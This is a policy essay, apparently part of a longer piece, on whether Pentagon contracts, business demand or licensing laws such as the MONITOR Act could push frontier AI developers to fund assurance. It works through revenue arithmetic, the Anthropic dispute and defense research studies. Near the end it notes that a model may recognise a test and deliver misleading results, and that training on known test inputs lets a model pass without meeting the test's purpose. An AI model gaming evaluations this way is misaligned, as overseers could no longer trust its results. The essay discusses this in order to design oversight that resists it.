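The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic had ceilings of $200 million each. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd put the two companies' combined annualized revenue at $100 billion by July 2026. Together, the two contract ceilings equal 0.4% of that revenue.

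The current share is smaller. OpenAI's ceiling covers two years (Biddle, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026), so the contract is worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic has lost its military business, and an appeals court upheld its exclusion in September (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The two companies' combined revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion in August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number*. Military contracts therefore account for at most $100 million of that $105 billion, or about 0.1%.

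Axios (2026) cites a higher estimate of $120 billion, of which about $71 billion is Anthropic's. That would leave OpenAI with $49 billion in revenue, and the Pentagon's contract would be 0.2% of it. The Pentagon has since extended the deal to classified networks and redacted much of the paperwork, so the true share could be higher.

Consider what a contract of this size could achieve with a developer that has $50 billion in annual revenue and keeps half of it after paying to run its models. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives roughly that margin for Anthropic. Suppose the Pentagon makes the full $100 million a year depend on assurance, which no published contract does. The assurance work occupies 100 specialists for a year and costs $20 million. It also delays a new model by a month, which costs the developer 10% of that month's revenue. The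 table shows the one-year result in millions of dollars.

| Scenario | State sales (S) | Other customers (C) | Work (W) | Delay (D) | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contract alone, one month's delay | 50 | 0 | 20 | 208 | −178 |
| Contract alone, no delay | 50 | 0 | 20 | 0 | +30 |
| One month's delay, and 1% more sales to other customers | 50 | 250 | 20 | 208 | +72 |

The 10% figure is a guess and is probably low. The two companies' combined revenue grew by about 18% a month between January and August, so a developer whose growth stopped for a month could lose considerably more than 10%.

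Delaying a release matters far more than the cost of the work. The contract would pay for the specialists and about four days of delay. The Pentagon could therefore plausibly buy assurance that doesn't hold up a release, such as proofs about the software that confines an agent. Engineers can write those proofs while the model is still in training and reuse them for the next model. The Pentagon has little chance of buying an evaluation that holds up a release for a month.

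State spending could grow enough to change this. The developer in the example would break even on a month's delay if about $460 million a year in state sales, less than 1% of its revenue, depended on assurance. *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, by Dawson, Denford and Desouza, reports $7.2 billion in committed federal AI spending, more than ten times the 2024 figure. The contracts could eventually be worth $91.8 billion, nearly all of it from the Defense Department. Companies such as Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton dominate these contracts, but they can build on frontier models, so the Pentagon could require its contractors to use only models that come with specified evidence. That would give it much more influence over frontier developers than its direct contracts with them do.

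A subsidy would do less to change developers' choices. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing to sell shares. A grant of a few million dollars can pay for university research, but it won't change such a company's release schedule.

### What the Anthropic dispute adds

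Anthropic refused to loosen its limits on military use in February 2026, lost the Pentagon's business and kept growing. Its annualized revenue had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July, according to Epoch AI. This is only one case, and Anthropic might have grown even faster with the Pentagon as a customer, but it is consistent with the arithmetic above.

The Pentagon may have needed Anthropic more than the reverse. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a fast-tracked migration to other companies' models. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reported that it was still unclear in late October whether the department had found an adequate replacement.

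That also means the Pentagon enforced a condition to its own detriment, which it rarely did with the Orange Book. It could presumably enforce an assurance requirement as firmly if it cared as much about assurance as about freedom of use.

The dispute also shows that developers don't act only on profit, as does Anthropic's later behavior, which couldn't have been predicted from profit on state sales alone. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the company wouldn't slow down unless the whole industry did. A month later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

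### If commercial buyers also want reliability

About 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, according to Futurum Group. On the $71 billion estimate, that is $57 billion a year. If better assurance raised those sales by 1%, Anthropic would gain $570 million a year, nearly six times the yearly ceiling of OpenAI's Pentagon contract. C could easily be the largest term on the left side of the inequality for frontier AI, whereas it was close to zero for DEC.

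Businesses have a plausible reason to pay for strong evidence that an AI agent is reliable. Suppose a company pays $10 for an agent to complete a task, then pays an employee $15 to check the result. If the evidence let the company check only one task in ten, it would save an average of $13.50 per task, which is more than the agent costs.

But it's hard to say how many businesses are in this position. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% reported AI cost savings below 10%. The time people spend checking AI's work may partly explain the low savings. The survey only covers savings, though, and a disappointed customer might switch to a cheaper model.

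Businesses also can't pay extra for reliability they can't see. Even with a small budget, a government could help by publishing a test that private buyers can use to compare models. Unlike the Orange Book's secrecy labels, a measured failure rate for an agent that handles payments could be as useful to a bank as to an army's supply staff.

### What defense research money has done elsewhere

Two economic studies looked at how defense money affects what companies develop, though neither is about assurance. *Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) studied a US Air Force grant program that simultaneously ran conventional competitions, in which the Air Force specified what it wanted, and open ones, in which companies suggested their own ideas.

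Within each competition, the researchers compared applicants just above the cutoff for an award with those just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. These companies should be similar in most other ways, so later differences between them are probably due to the award. An earlier version of *Opening up Military Innovation* measured military adoption by defense contracts outside the grant program, and commercial innovation by venture capital and patents. Open awards increased both. Conventional awards had no positive effect on new technology, but they tied companies more closely to the grant program.

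This counts against specifying every step of a proof, but a ministry can be strict about a property and flexible about the method. It might require that an agent can reach the internet only through one approved channel, and let developers decide how to show this, as civil aviation regulators mostly do. The study also examined only research grants to small businesses, which have much more to gain from an Air Force award than OpenAI does. A fully open competition risks attracting mostly proposals for new capabilities.

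*The Intellectual Spoils of War* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2025) examines whether public research money replaces private money or attracts more of it. Governments may fund industries that are already growing, so a simple comparison of public and private spending could mislead. The paper therefore uses predicted changes in defense research spending, which often depend on military and political events rather than on an industry's prospects. Its data cover industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and individual companies in France.

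On average, a 10% increase in government-funded research led to a 5% to 6% increase in privately funded research, according to the 2019 version by Moretti and colleagues. In an industry where companies spend $100 million a year on research and the government spends $20 million, an extra $2 million from the government would lead companies to spend another $5 million to $6 million.

The same calculation gives an absurd result for frontier AI. DARPA's ANSR program has cost about $12 million a year. If frontier companies spent $50 billion a year on research, a 10% increase in ANSR's funding, or $1.2 million, would supposedly lead them to spend at least $2.5 billion more. The average applies to industries where the government already pays for a reasonable share of the research, and it is of little use for predicting what happens in one where that share is tiny.

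The study also measures total research, while AI safety depends on the balance between assurance and capabilities. If public money attracts equal amounts of private money to both, the balance doesn't change. The result does support funding assurance specifically, especially at the smaller companies that make verification tools, where a government grant can still be a large part of the budget.

### Buying assurance or requiring it by law

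A legal requirement can cover every customer. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill is not law. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

The law would in effect put AI developers in the position of aircraft manufacturers, which also need approval for their products. For the developer with $50 billion in revenue, up to $25 billion a year in profit after running costs could depend on approval, compared with $50 million from the Pentagon contract, so the incentive would be about 500 times as strong. A month's delay would cost less than 1% of the $25 billion, and probably less than the $208 million in the table, since rivals would need approval too.

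The threat of government action may already influence developers more than contracts do. During a standoff between Anthropic and the Trump administration in June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported one analyst's view that OpenAI might now hesitate before releasing its next model, for fear of an order that could cost it billions. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would effectively formalize the administration's current approach. They also report that a White House body has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

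A law's effect depends on the quality of the evaluation behind it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed a different proposal, in which a government center must evaluate each model before release. The center couldn't block a model, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline, so the rule could ensure evaluation before release only when the center had the staff and tools to finish on time. The MONITOR Act would rely on independent verification organizations instead of direct government testing. That should add capacity, but if developers choose and pay these organizations, the lenient ones may get the most business.

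Approval before release also would not cover models that a developer uses only internally. The SAFE AI Act, a rival draft, would have government evaluators test models before internal use as well.

Procurement is a better way to try out a requirement than a licensing law. If the Pentagon asks for a useless test in one contract, it wastes some money and can drop the test next time. A useless test in a licensing law delays every new model and is harder to remove. Nobody can yet prove much about how a frontier model behaves, so a law that demanded such proofs would either stop all releases or lead to waivers. A requirement to contain agents is easier to specify, and the Pentagon could use a few contracts to learn what it costs before Congress applies it to everyone.

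### Reliability may speed up deployment

Commanders use systems they trust, so more reliable AI could lead to more military use of AI. Suppose a system flies 1,000 missions a year and makes a serious error in 1% of them, or ten a year. If engineers halve the error rate and commanders then use the system three times as often, it will make 15. People who oppose autonomous weapons altogether would have reason to object even to perfect reliability, because it could lead to wider use.

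One reply is that the Pentagon isn't waiting for models to become reliable before using them. It wants new models within 30 days of their release, and it asked OpenAI for a version with "minimal refusal rates", according to documents that Biddle obtained. OpenAI says it rejected that wording and that the signed contract omits it. If the Pentagon will use unreliable models anyway, making them more reliable prevents errors and increases their use less than it otherwise would.

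The request also shows that an army and a safety researcher can mean different things by reliability. A model that obeys every order is predictable, but it offers no protection against a bad one. The objection is therefore strongest against paying for better average performance. It is weaker against isolation and hard limits, which reduce the damage from each error, and against honest measurement, which can give officials a reason not to use a system.

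### Secrecy may keep results from spreading

*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of documents on the 2025 contracts. Biddle's publication had to sue to get them, and many are heavily redacted. Dawson and colleagues doubt that other countries will share in the advances, because nearly all federal AI spending is for defense. Export controls could further restrict access to the advances, as they did with the best Orange Book systems.

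Evidence from other industries is more encouraging. Moretti and colleagues found that when one country's government funds more research in an industry, companies in the same industry abroad also spend more on research. But their result is about research in general, and classified AI work may spread less.

OpenAI also sells to civilians, so what its engineers learn on a military contract can improve its other products even if nobody publishes it. Less will carry over if the military version differs a lot from the civilian one. Vincent reports that the Pentagon has begun to deploy frontier models tuned for military use, and tests of a tuned model may not apply to the original. Rival developers would also learn little from unpublished work.

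A contract can keep a weapon secret while making the tools public, as DARPA's programs have done. The Pentagon could set similar terms for AI assurance and keep only the test inputs secret, because a developer that knows them can train its model to pass.

### Suppliers may pass the test and miss its purpose

A supplier has a reason to do the cheapest work that passes. Suppose that thorough work costs $20 million and a superficial version that would probably pass costs $5 million, which saves the supplier $15 million. If getting caught means losing the $50 million in profit from the contract, thorough work is more profitable only if the chance of getting caught is above 30%.

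A licensing law raises both the penalty for cutting corners and the gain from it. A developer that is caught could lose a month of sales, which would cost the one in the example about $2.1 billion in profit. A 1% chance of that loss would be enough to deter it from skipping the $15 million of work. But if cutting corners also avoids a month's delay, it saves $223 million, and the chance would have to be about 11%.

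With AI, even an honest company may deliver misleading results, because its model may recognize the test.

Buyers can make gaming harder by changing the tests often, giving a red team the kind of access that the HACMS attackers had, and withholding part of the payment until the system has worked well in use. If they ask for proofs, they should write the top-level requirement themselves and employ people who can tell whether the supplier's formal version matches it.
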